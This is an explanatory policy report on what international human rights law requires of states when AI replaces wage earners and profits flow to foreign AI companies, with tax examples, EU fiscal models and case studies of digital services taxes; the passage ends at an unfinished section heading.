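# State human rights obligations when AI income accrues to foreign-owned capital

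## What is the problem, and which law applies to it?

Economic and social rights include the rights to health care, education, work, housing and social security. About 170 states have bound themselves by treaty to provide for these rights, and they pay for most of this with taxes. In rich countries, wages are the largest source of tax revenue. When artificial intelligence (AI) does work that employees used to do, part of the money that paid them can go to the company that owns the software, which often pays its tax in another country. The state where the employees worked then has less to spend on these rights, just when some of its people need more help. The legal problem is what human rights law requires of that state, and whether it requires anything of the state where the AI company is based.

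### A call centre becomes a subscription

Suppose a British firm spends £10 million a year on call-centre staff, including the employer's social security contributions. The *Overview* of wage taxes in 2025, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives rates for a single British worker without children on the average wage. Income tax takes 15.4 per cent of the total labour cost, the worker's social security contributions 4.9 per cent and the employer's contributions 12.0 per cent. At those rates, the state would receive about £3.2 million and the staff would take home the other £6.8 million. The state's share would probably be lower in practice, because call-centre staff tend to earn less than the average wage.

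Now the firm dismisses the staff and pays a foreign company £4 million a year for an AI service. That figure is also invented, and the example assumes that the corporate tax rate is 25 per cent and that the staff find no other work.

| Tax | With staff | With the AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on the wages | £1.54 million | None |
| Social contributions, both kinds | £1.69 million | None |
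| Consumption tax (VAT) | Due on much of what the staff buy with £6.8 million | Due on what they can still afford; the firm normally reclaims any VAT on the subscription |
| Corporate tax on the British firm | Unchanged | Up to £1.5 million more, if the firm keeps its £6 million saving as profit |
| Corporate tax on the AI company | None | Depends on its profit, and usually goes to another state |

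At best, Britain recovers a little under half of the lost wage taxes by taxing the firm's higher profit. It recovers less if competition makes the firm cut its prices, because customers pay no income tax on what they save. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues describe the same mechanism for whole economies in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. They say that income moves from wages to profits, which most OECD countries tax more lightly, and that governments lose their taxing rights "entirely" where the profits go to companies with headquarters abroad. In the call-centre case, Britain loses those rights over the profit inside the £4 million fee but keeps them over the £6 million that stays with the British firm.

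Much also depends on whether the staff soon find work at similar pay. If they do, the wage taxes return and Britain may end up ahead. If not, the state loses those taxes while taking on the cost of supporting the staff, a combination that Human Rights Watch stresses. The loss for a whole country has to be calculated separately, but the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) shows how much governments depend on taxing wages. Social contributions and personal income tax together brought in 49 per cent of tax revenue in the average member country in 2023, compared with 12 per cent from corporate income tax. (Personal income tax also falls on pensions and investments, but wages supplied most of it in all 29 countries that gave a breakdown.) This dependence has grown recently, with personal income tax revenue rising in 28 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024 as governments raised effective tax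 rates on labour (OECD, 2025).

Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one. In July 2026 Centrica, the owner of British Gas, announced about 1,300 job cuts, some of which it had already made (Job and Chourasia, *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs*, Reuters). The plan would shrink its customer operations workforce by about 14 per cent (*British Gas owner Centrica plans overhaul with 1,300 job cuts*, STV News). Whether AI is the cause is in dispute. A month earlier the company had insisted that AI had nothing to do with the first 500 cuts, but when it confirmed the rest, it mentioned the "targeted deployment of AI tools" (*British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs*, CXM). Its chief executive attributed the fall in phone support to customers now preferring to go online, according to an IBTimes UK report on the cuts (2026).

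Purchases of outside AI services are easier to document. The telecoms company Virgin Media O2 has begun routing some broadband fault calls to a voice agent it developed with Sierra, an American AI company. These calls are a small share of the total, and customers can still reach a person, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026).

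Most employers have not gone as far as the invented firm. The research company Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service and found that only 21 per cent had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 per cent of the workforce (Gibson, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, 2026). The outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people and earned US$40 billion in 2025, is still adding jobs (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). The call centre therefore illustrates how the money would move, but it is poor evidence of how much has moved so far.

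### Where the AI is used, who owns it and where the owner pays tax

The host state is the country where a firm uses the AI and where the work disappears. The home state is the country where the company that owns the AI is based or is resident for tax. In the invented case, Britain is the host state, and the United States is the home state if the AI company is American.

The first definition does not fit offshore call centres well. Centrica's plan included cuts to support work outsourced overseas. When an AI service in Britain replaces an agent in Manila, the British firm keeps the saving and Britain can tax it. The Philippines loses the wage and has jurisdiction over neither the customer nor the firm. It is worse off than the host state in the table, which can at least tax the higher profit of the firm that switched to AI.

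The company that bills a customer may not be based in the home state. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) contract with a company in Ireland, and customers everywhere else contract with the American company. OpenAI similarly serves EU users through a Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, which became their direct provider on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland*. But OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for that year describe it as only an agent in its contracts with customers. It earns its revenue from its parent on a "cost-plus" basis, which means the parent covers its costs and adds a margin.

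The Dublin company's balance sheet at the end of 2024, a year in which it had an average of 17 staff, shows €27.0 million owed in VAT but only €0.44 million in accumulated profit since its foundation in 2023. VAT on a digital service sold to a consumer in the EU goes to the consumer's own country, so a host state does get some revenue from these sales. But the cost-plus arrangement leaves any large profit with the American parent, so Ireland, where the seller is based, has little to tax. A state that hopes to replace lost wage taxes by taxing AI profits may also have to wait, because there may be no large profit anywhere yet. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent more than that, as TechSpot reported from leaked financial documents.

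When income crosses a border, the state where it is earned may claim the right to tax it (source taxation), and so may the state where its owner is resident (residence taxation). Britain could claim the right to tax the profit on the £4 million subscription because the customer and the work are there, and the United States could do so because the AI company is resident there. Most tax treaties give the right to tax business profits to the state of residence, unless the foreign company has a permanent establishment, meaning a fixed presence, in the source country. A company that sells over the internet may not need a fixed presence there.

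A state can also try to tax the payment itself through a withholding tax, which requires the customer to hold back part of the fee. But Anthropic's terms require the customer to top up the fee until Anthropic receives what it would have received without the tax, so the state may end up collecting the tax from its own firm. With a 10 per cent withholding tax on a £4 million subscription, the British firm would have to pay about £4.44 million, of which £0.44 million would go to the state and £4 million to Anthropic.

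### The Covenant and the Committee

The main treaty on economic and social rights is the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (the Covenant). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 16 December 1966, and it entered into force on 3 January 1976. *The UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights, gives the number of parties as 171. Britain and Ireland are parties, but the United States is not.

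Several of its articles apply to the dismissed call-centre staff. Article 6 recognises the right to work, including the opportunity to earn a living by work that a person "freely chooses or accepts", and requires states to take steps that include training programmes and policies for full employment. It does not entitle anyone to keep a particular job. Other articles cover social security, an adequate standard of living, health and education, so they also apply to everyone who relies on services funded by taxes on wages.

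How much a state must do about all of these rights depends on article 2(1), which the Right to Education Initiative reproduces in full. Each state undertakes to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", which ties the duty to money and makes a fall in revenue legally relevant. The steps must aim at "achieving progressively" everyone's full enjoyment of the rights, so the state is allowed time. The state must also act "individually and through international assistance and co-operation", a phrase that has led to a long argument about what states owe to people in other countries.

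The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the Committee) monitors the Covenant. It has eighteen members. States that are parties to the Covenant nominate them and the UN's Economic and Social Council elects them for four years, but they serve as individual experts rather than government representatives, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* explains. The Committee is one of ten UN treaty bodies, each of which monitors a human rights treaty.

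The weight of a claim about AI and tax depends on the kind of document it rests on. The Covenant is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. A general comment is a published interpretation of the treaty by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, addressed to all parties. GI-ESCR, the Global Initiative for Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, calls general comments "authoritative interpretations" and distinguishes them from the binding texts. They can go well beyond the treaty's wording. The Covenant does not mention water, but the Committee derived a right to it in a general comment of 2002, and *UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a profile on the UN's humanitarian information service ReliefWeb, now lists water and sanitation among the rights that the Covenant enshrines. In General Comment No. 3 of 1990, the Committee similarly interpreted the phrase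 "available resources" to include resources that the international community makes available, citing the drafters' intention.

Concluding observations set out the Committee's concerns and recommendations for one state, after it has examined that state's report. A state must submit a report within two years of joining the Covenant and every five years after that, according to ESCR-Net's *Background Information on the ICESCR*. Like general comments, concluding observations do not bind the state by themselves, and their legal weight is contested. The Committee also issues shorter statements on single topics. One of them, *Tax policy and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2025), accepts that states may design their own tax systems, but only in ways consistent with their human rights obligations.

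The Committee and most scholars divide a state's obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. To respect a right, the state must not itself interfere with people's enjoyment of it. To protect a right, it must prevent others, including companies, from interfering. To fulfil a right, it must take active steps, through laws, budgets and public services, so that people can enjoy it. Lost revenue affects the duty to fulfil most, because providing clinics, schools and pensions costs more than refraining from interference.

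None of these rules was written with AI in mind. The Covenant dates from 1966, and the Committee's statement on tax, adopted in February 2025, does not mention AI. Its closest passage suggests that states adequately tax the profits of large companies, in particular multinationals "domiciled or operating in the State Party". The statement leaves open whether an AI company "operates" in Britain when it sells a subscription there from Dublin or San Francisco. Applying this law to AI income therefore requires an inference, which a state may reject while accepting the treaty's full text.

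The call centre raises three legal questions. The first is what Britain, as the host state, must still deliver to its people once the wage taxes have gone. The second is whether the lost revenue excuses Britain for delivering less, which depends partly on whether "available resources" means only the money a government has or also the money it could raise. The third is whether the home state owes anything to people in Britain or the Philippines, who are neither its citizens nor on its territory. This last question is complicated for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, because it has never ratified the Covenant.

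## How much public revenue can a country lose when AI income goes to foreign owners?

The loss is harder to estimate for a whole country than for the single firm in the call-centre example, because AI can also make the economy grow, raise or lower wages and change what public services cost. The figures below come from economic models rather than tax records. In one model of the European Union, automation improves the public budget by about 1.5 per cent of output if Europeans own the new machines and governments do not expand public services. If foreigners own the machines and pay tax on them only at home, the same automation worsens the budget by 2.9 per cent of output.

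### The budget when residents own the machines

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, who built this model for *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), start from an accounting identity. They measure everything as a share of value added, which is the value of what the economy produces and is close to GDP. With their EU tax rates for 2023 filled in, the identity is:

deficit = E − 0.370 × L − 0.196 × (1 − L) − 0.196 × (1 − E) − other items

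E is spending on public services such as schools and health care, which came to 18.3 per cent of value added. L is the share of value added that goes to employees, 51.9 per cent, and the rest (1 − L) is capital income. The state takes 37.0 per cent of labour income, 19.6 per cent of capital income and 19.6 per cent of private consumption. The other items are the remaining taxes, minus pensions, other cash benefits and all other spending except interest on debt. When a euro of income moves from wages to capital, the state loses 17.4 cents.

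In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines and software perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and by 2.5 points in public services. Each newly automated task costs 20 per cent less at first. If the two sectors kept their relative sizes, employees' share of value added would fall by about 4.5 points. Multiplying that by 0.174 gives a revenue loss of 0.79 points of value added.

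The final effect on the deficit depends mostly on what governments do with public services. As people grow richer, they want more health care and education. If governments meet that demand, services expand by about 11 per cent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points. If governments instead provide the same school places and hospital treatments as before, the economy outgrows the cost of those services and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without changing the deficit.

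Bastani and colleagues estimate that a rise of 0.87 points would equal about two-thirds of the increase in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070. The rise would be 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because Slovakia taxes labour much more heavily than capital. These are scenarios, not forecasts. Labour's share of income has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades, so at that pace a shock of this size would take at least 25 years.

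### The same economy with foreign owners

These results all assume that EU residents own the capital. Bastani and colleagues next assume that residents keep the capital they already have, but foreign investors finance everything that automation adds. The table gives the change in the deficit, in percentage points of value added.

| Owners of the added capital | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
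|---|---|---|
| EU residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, under residence taxation | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners, under source taxation | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The fixed-services column is easy to check. Automation enlarges the capital stock by 27 per cent, so foreigners end up owning about 21 per cent of the total (27 out of 127). Capital income is by then about 53 per cent of value added, so about 11.2 per cent of value added goes abroad. Under residence taxation, the host state loses its 19.6 per cent capital tax on that money. It also loses its 19.6 per cent consumption tax, because the owners spend the money elsewhere. Together the two rates come to about 39 per cent, so the state loses 4.4 points of value added, which turns an improvement of 1.5 points into a deterioration of 2.9.

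Under source taxation, the host state keeps the capital tax and loses only the consumption tax on what the owners take home, about 1.8 points of value added a year. The right to tax this income at source is therefore worth more than 2.5 points a year to the host state, although tax treaties often take that right away. This estimate may be too high, because Bastani and colleagues do not model foreign investors demanding a higher return to make up for the tax.

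The two residence-taxation results are the same because foreign ownership also removes most of the extra demand for services. Residents gain income only through wages, which rise by 2.8 per cent, so they want little more health care or education than before.

Foreigners would probably not finance all of the new capital. If services are held fixed, the loss is proportional to the foreign share, so the deficit would rise only if foreigners owned more than about 35 per cent of what automation adds. The model also leaves out income that Europeans receive from abroad. Europeans who hold shares in American AI companies would bring some of the profit back, and their governments could tax it.

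### A larger deficit with slightly more revenue

Tax revenue can rise even while the deficit grows as a share of the economy. The next table applies the model's tax rates to the fixed-services case, per €100 of value added before automation. Totals may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Before | EU owners | Foreign owners, residence taxation | Foreign owners, source taxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
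| Value added | €100 | €114 | €114 | €114 |
| Labour tax | €19.2 | €19.7 | €19.7 | €19.7 |
| Capital tax | €9.4 | €12.0 | €9.4 | €12.0 |
| Consumption tax | €16.0 | €18.8 | €16.2 | €16.7 |
| Revenue from the three taxes | €44.6 | €50.4 | €45.4 | €48.4 |
| Cost of the fixed services | €18.3 | €18.6 | €18.6 | €18.6 |

Even in the worst column, the state collects €0.80 more than before, and the same services cost only €0.30 more, so it could keep every school and hospital running. But it loses nearly all of the €5.80 in extra revenue that economic growth would have brought with EU owners.

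The deficit still rises by 2.9 points because Bastani and colleagues let the rest of the budget, including pensions and benefits, grow as fast as value added. They warn that this assumption matters more when the owners are foreign, since output then grows much faster than residents' income. If the rest of the budget grew only as fast as wages, the state would be about €0.20 short. In this model, therefore, foreign ownership does much more to stop a state from improving what it provides than to force cuts. It also makes GDP a poor guide to what the state can afford, which matters if a human rights body uses GDP to judge a state's means.

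This result depends on full employment. In the model, workers replaced by machines all find other work, and Bastani and colleagues accept that their results probably understate the pressure if automation reduces employment. The result also depends on a plentiful supply of capital. When they hold the capital stock fixed, as might happen in the short run, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent instead of rising, though they ran that test only with domestic owners.

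### When the money leaves as a licence fee

Bastani and colleagues treat AI as ordinary capital that earns a competitive return. But an AI company with few rivals could charge well above its costs and collect the money as a fee for using its software. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models this for a country like Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company.

The simulation has 2,000 households, robots that do routine work, and AI that does office work. The AI company's owner takes a quarter of the value that the office-work side of the economy produces, beyond the cost of computing and staff. In the mature economy, this surplus equals 13.1 per cent of national output and leaves the country every period as a licence fee.

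Corporate tax raises almost nothing in this economy. The local firm deducts the fee from its taxable profit as a business cost, and competition has eliminated the profit on the machines. A tax on the surplus at the 25 per cent corporate rate of the call-centre example would have raised about 3.3 per cent of output.

Wossnig tests several other taxes on the same economy:

- A 15 per cent tax on income from robots raises 1.5 per cent of output but does not touch the licence fee.
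- A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue in the host country raises 3.7 per cent of output.
- A 30 per cent withholding tax on the fee brings in 4.0 per cent of output, which the state in this test pays straight back to residents.

Moving the AI company's servers into the country does not change long-run revenue, because the surplus belongs to the owner of the model wherever the computers are. This qualifies the favourable results for source taxation in the EU. A tax on profits earned in the country would not be enough if the income left as a deductible fee. The host state would need to tax the fee or the sales.

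A yearly outflow could also change who owns the rest of the economy. In the simulation, if the host state does not tax the fee, the foreign owner uses the money to buy local companies and ends up with 69 per cent of the capital stock. The levy on AI revenue reduces that share to 51 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because foreign owners in this version can spend their earnings only on assets in the host country. Wossnig says that adding trade in goods turns the single ownership figure into a range.

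The size of the surplus is an assumption too. Wossnig calls the rate of one quarter illustrative and bases it on evidence about the prices that dominant American firms charge. If the AI company's pricing power grew with automation, the surplus could double to a quarter of output. It could also shrink if rivals drove prices down. The leading AI companies were still losing money when the paper appeared in June 2026. The simulated economy is also far more automated than any existing one, with machines able to do at least 95 per cent of tasks. The ranking of the taxes is therefore more useful than the estimates of how much they raise.

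### When displaced workers do not find new jobs

The EU model leaves out staff who stay out of work and need support, which the call-centre example suggested could be the most expensive outcome. Ieong and colleagues, writing for the Windfall Trust, include it in six simulations of an average OECD country over ten years. Total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and falls by up to 15 per cent in the least favourable. When they add the cost of supporting displaced workers, the net decline reaches 28 per cent, with spending assumptions they call "relatively modest".

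In the low-impact scenario, at the mild end of that range, 12 per cent of workers lose their jobs, including translators, paralegals and junior software developers, according to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*. Domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains from AI, and the net effect on the budget is close to zero. Deric Cheng, who co-wrote the paper, told the newspaper that this was "a little less disruptive than we might have expected". Because the scenario combines limited job losses with mostly domestic gains, comparing the best and worst cases does not show how much of the loss comes from foreign ownership alone.

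The EU model offers a rough comparison. In the euro table, foreign ownership under residence taxation leaves the state with 10 per cent less revenue than EU ownership would (€45.4 instead of €50.4), even with no permanent job losses. Unemployment would reduce revenue further. Ieong and colleagues say their results are not predictions and expect them to vary widely between countries, depending on tax systems, demographics and how AI affects import and export prices.

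### Reasons to expect smaller losses

Some economists think that economic growth will make up for the lost revenue. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calculated that labour's share of American income would have to drop from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. Even after such a drop, growth would bring revenue back above its old level a year later.

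That calculation is compatible with the EU model, in which labour's share also falls by about five points while revenue rises. The disagreement is over what to compare revenue with. ITIF asks whether the state collects fewer dollars than the year before, while Bastani and colleagues ask whether revenue keeps up with the economy and with what people expect from public services. The American result is also less reassuring for other countries, because the United States can tax AI profits that would flow out of a host state.

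Growth might improve the budget less than its headline rate suggests. In TaxProf Blog's *How potential AI futures would play out in the current tax system* (2026), Iselin and Nunn explain that a falling labour share reduces the extra revenue from growth, because the tax system treats capital income more favourably than labour income. They add that revenue could rise if AI widens wage gaps. Public spending can also grow with the economy. The News' *What AI windfall?* reports that Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects AI to have only a tiny effect on American debt over a decade, partly because social security claims rise with average wages.

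Wages may rise much more slowly than output, though, which would make benefits linked to wages easier to afford. In the EU model with domestic owners, linking all cash benefits to wages would cut their cost by about 1.5 points of value added, more than enough to cover the 0.87-point rise in the deficit. But pensioners and people on benefits would receive a shrinking share of a growing economy.

Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit falls when AI makes teachers or doctors more productive instead of replacing them, because the same services then cost less. But if public services follow demand and replace employees with machines as fast as the private sector does, the deficit rises by 0.92 points, compared with 0.83 if they do not automate at all. Automation makes the services cheaper, but people then want more of them, and more income moves from wages to capital. AI may also create new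 kinds of work, which would help protect the wages that states tax. The model accounts for this only indirectly, by counting automation net of new tasks.

Countries can also gain from AI they do not own. The OECD paper *AI meets trade* (2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person in OECD and G20 economies over the next decade. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit from cheaper imports, although they need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive. Cheaper imports make households better off, but they raise public revenue only if people spend what they save on something the state taxes.

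The EU model holds tax rates constant in all its loss estimates. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect the main burden of taxation to move away from labour. Arun Advani, who directs a tax research centre at Warwick university, told the Financial Times that "you could do a lot with a consumption tax" if AI made many goods and services cheaper. In the worst EU case, closing the gap of 2.9 points would require raising the consumption tax from 19.6 to about 23.6 per cent. That is a large increase, but a European government could make it. Residents would pay it, but it would not reach the income that foreign owners spend abroad.

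### What is known about poorer countries

None of these models gives a figure for a low-income country, but existing evidence suggests that such countries face less direct displacement from AI. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), which announces its *World Development Report 2026*, estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make noticeably more productive are much closer, at 16.2 and 18.7 per cent. The report itself also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

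Low-income countries also depend less on payroll taxes, partly because social insurance covers relatively few of their workers. They therefore have less revenue to lose when income moves from wages to profits, the first kind of loss in the EU model. But the additional loss from foreign ownership depends on the tax rates on capital and consumption, not on labour. A country that taxed both capital income and consumption at 10 per cent would still lose revenue equal to about 2.2 per cent of value added if 11 per cent of value added flowed abroad.

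The outflow might be smaller in a poor country, where firms have fewer jobs to automate, but almost all of the advanced AI used there would be foreign. According to the World Bank, a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models and the chips and data centres behind them. The Bank says this makes other countries dependent but also saves them money, because they can adapt existing models without paying billions to develop their own. Governments might recover some of the lost revenue by using AI to collect taxes more effectively.

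The growth that reduces the losses in the EU model may not reach countries that sell office work to foreign clients. In that model, output rises in the same economy where machines replace workers, whereas in the Manila example the gain is in Britain. The World Bank reports that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially in firms with strong links to the world economy.

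## Why can a country not simply tax the foreign owners of AI?

A parliament can pass a tax on the profits of foreign AI companies, but collecting it is difficult. Tax treaties usually prevent it, and even without a treaty, the tax office has little to seize from a company with no staff or property in the country. Governments have found several ways to recover some of the money, but many of these partly tax the country's own residents, and one has provoked American threats of 100 per cent tariffs.

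### Profit without an office

Under tax treaties, a country cannot tax a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a permanent establishment there. An office or a branch counts, and in some cases so does an agent who acts for the company. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), traces the rule to 1928. The rule made sense when a company could hardly sell much in a country without opening premises there.

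Suppose £1 million of the £4 million AI subscription in the call-centre example is profit. If the American company ran the service from an office in Britain, Britain could tax that office's profit, raising up to £250,000 at a rate of 25 per cent. If the company runs the service from abroad, Britain gets nothing, even though the customer, the callers and the dismissed staff are all in Britain. This is true however much the company sells there. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there, according to Human Rights Watch.

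Treaties give the source country more right to tax passive income, such as interest or royalties (payments for the use of patents, copyrights and similar property). Many let it tax royalties up to an agreed rate, even if the recipient has no office there. This gives governments a reason to argue that a software fee is a royalty.

### When the AI company has a local subsidiary

A British subsidiary would pay British tax, but only on the profit it reports. If it signed the £4 million contract, spent £300,000 on local staff and paid its American parent £3.68 million for the right to use the AI model, it would report a profit of £20,000 and owe £5,000 in tax.

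Tax law tries to prevent abuse of such payments by requiring related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. This method, called transfer pricing, works best when there are similar sales to compare, but Hebous and colleagues note that there often are none for services and intellectual property. Such payments are common, as trade within corporate groups made up 54 per cent of American exports of digitally deliverable services in 2023. Most of this trade may be legitimate. They cite an estimate that tax planning drives 13 to 25 per cent of royalty flows between countries and that it cost governments $3.3 billion to $8 billion in 2018.

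Latif (2024) warns in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda* that AI companies can reduce their tax by spreading their research, data processing and intellectual property across several countries. She gives no figures for this, and OpenAI's Irish accounts suggest a simpler arrangement in which any large profit stays with the American parent. It makes little difference to the host state whether the money goes to California or to a tax haven.

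States can respond by refusing to let companies deduct suspicious payments. Australia does this for very large groups that pay related companies in places with tax rates below 15 per cent. Britain had a separate tax on diverted profits, with a punitive rate meant to make companies change their behaviour. HMRC counts £735 million raised by the tax itself and about £7 billion in other taxes from related investigations and restructurings. Britain repealed the tax in 2026 and moved the charge into corporation tax. Such rules do little when a British firm buys AI directly from an unrelated supplier, because the price is genuine.

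### What the host state could collect instead

The table applies the main options to the same £4 million subscription, with £1 million of profit inside it. The rates are examples.

| Option | Revenue from the subscription | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding tax of 10 per cent | £400,000 | Treaties often forbid or cap it, and the customer may end up paying |
| Digital services tax of 2 per cent | £80,000, if the tax covers AI services | American retaliation; companies pass on the cost |
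| Significant economic presence rule, with tax at 25 per cent | Anywhere from nothing to £250,000 | Treaties usually override it, and there is no agreed way to measure the local profit |
| VAT of 20 per cent | £800,000, which the firm normally reclaims | Does not tax the owner's profit |
| Leaving the tax treaty | Depends on the tax that follows | Collection is still difficult, and double taxation becomes more likely |
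| Public fund that buys AI shares | None, but the state earns dividends and gains | The state must pay for the shares first |

### Taxing the payment

A withholding tax is simple to run when a local business is paying, because the tax office can hold that business responsible. For sales to consumers, Uruguay and Paraguay make financial intermediaries withhold the tax instead.

Under a tax treaty, a country's right to tax a payment depends largely on how the payment is classified. Fees for access to software or cloud computing are traditionally seen as business profits, which the source country cannot tax unless the supplier has a permanent establishment there. Some governments now treat these fees as royalties. That would not help Britain tax an American supplier, because the US-UK treaty does not allow source tax on royalties either.

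The United Nations publishes a model treaty for countries to use in negotiations, and its recent versions give source countries more taxing rights. Article 12B, added in 2021, lets them tax automated digital services even when the provider has no permanent establishment there. The commentary suggests a rate of 3 or 4 per cent of the payment, which would be £120,000 to £160,000 on the subscription. An AI agent that answers calls would probably qualify as an automated service. A broader article on service fees, 12AA, followed in 2025. But Hebous and colleagues found neither article in any treaty in force. They found only versions of an older, narrower article on technical, managerial and consultancy fees.

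The economic objection is that a withholding tax ignores costs. In the example, £400,000 is 40 per cent of the AI company's profit, and the bill would be the same if the company were losing money, as several AI companies are. A supplier taxed this way has a strong reason to make the customer pay the tax, and Anthropic's terms already require it. Liu, Klemm and Lal (2025), in *Shaping Services Trade*, studied withholding taxes between 2005 and 2021. A rate one percentage point higher was associated with royalty imports about 4 per cent lower and technical service imports about 1 per cent lower. Part of that fall may come from companies shifting less profit, which governments want, and part from firms buying fewer useful services, but the trade data cannot separate the two.

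Forecasts for Article 12AA are just as contested. In a study for the International Chamber of Commerce, Oxford Economics predicted that lost trade and investment could cancel out the revenue. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, replied that the study exaggerated the costs and undervalued the protection against profit shifting.

### Digital services taxes and the American response

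A digital services tax applies to a company's gross revenue from users or customers in the country. Governments designed it to fall outside tax treaties, which makes it attractive. Britain charges 2 per cent; France, Italy and Spain charge 3 per cent; and Austria charges 5 per cent.

Most of these taxes would not apply to an AI subscription. They typically cover online advertising and platforms that connect buyers with sellers, although Türkiye also taxes some cloud computing and Nepal taxes all digital services from abroad. They also apply mainly to very large groups. In Britain, a group owes the tax only if it has at least £500 million in worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than £25 million from British users. Only 18 groups paid for the 2020–21 tax year, and five of them paid about 90 per cent of the total. In most countries that have such a tax, it raises less than 0.1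 per cent of tax revenue.

Much of the cost also appears to fall on local customers. Google adds a surcharge to its advertising bills in several countries, including 2 per cent in Britain and France. Before France introduced its tax, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that consumers would bear about 55 per cent of it, businesses using the platforms 40 per cent and the large internet companies only 5 per cent. In theory, a platform with almost no running costs might absorb the tax out of its profits. AI companies are less likely to do so, because every answer from a model uses computing power.

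The United States objects that these taxes single out its companies. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, calls the European tax base "dubious and gerrymandered", though it adds that an American tax on payments within multinational groups causes many of the same distortions.

On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. The tariff would override existing trade deals, he said, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The EU, which had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before, refused to give way, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026). Earlier that month Trump had threatened the same tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its tax,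 according to Feng (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Yicai. In July he announced a trade investigation of the EU under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American business. That dispute was about fines on technology companies, not taxes, but Washington has used the same law against digital taxes before, according to a trade specialist quoted by Feng.

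American pressure has also produced written commitments. By May 2026 the United States had concluded trade agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ecuador. Each partner promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" could cover a tax with a high revenue threshold, which may treat all companies alike on paper but still fall mostly on American ones.

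Some governments have withdrawn their taxes. Canada abandoned its 3 per cent tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. India abolished one levy in August 2024 and another in April 2025. The first repeal came before Trump returned to office, so his threats cannot explain it. Türkiye is keeping its tax but will halve the rate to 2.5 per cent in January 2027. The British, French, Italian, Spanish and Austrian taxes were all still in force when Hebous and colleagues published their survey in July 2026. Whether US retaliation against these taxes breaches human rights law depends on what a state owes to people abroad.

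### Kenya's attempt to redefine presence

Other governments have changed the definition of a taxable presence. Under a significant economic presence rule, a foreign company becomes liable for income tax once it has enough sales or users in the country, even if it has no office there. India, Indonesia, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia have adopted versions of this rule, but most tax treaties override it.

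Where no treaty applies, the state still has to decide how much profit to tax. The usual method assigns profit to the places where a company has its staff and assets and takes its risks. A company that only makes sales in the country has none of these there, so the method may assign it no profit. Kenya solved this with a formula that treats 10 per cent of a foreign company's digital sales as profit and taxes that amount at 30 per cent, which comes to 3 per cent of sales.

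Kenya is a good test of how much the treaties matter, because it has no tax treaty with the United States. In 2021 it introduced a 1.5 per cent digital service tax on foreign streaming services, ride-hailing apps, online marketplaces and similar businesses. Revenue grew gradually but was only $5 million in 2024. The 3 per cent levy replaced that tax in December 2024. According to Human Rights Watch, the two together brought in about $12 million in the fiscal year to June 2026, which is roughly 20 US cents per Kenyan.

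The low rate is only part of the explanation. At 3 per cent, $12 million in revenue means about $400 million of sales, so even a 10 per cent levy would raise only about $40 million if sales held up. Human Rights Watch blames the difficulty of enforcing the tax against companies abroad, and also mentions strong American pressure on Kenya. It compares the revenue with the needs of Mathare, an informal settlement in Nairobi where residents have spent years trying to get one public elementary school for an area of 100,000 people. It accepts that low revenue is not the only reason they don't have one. Kenya's figures cover all digital services, and AI probably accounts for little of the total so far.

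### Taxing what residents buy

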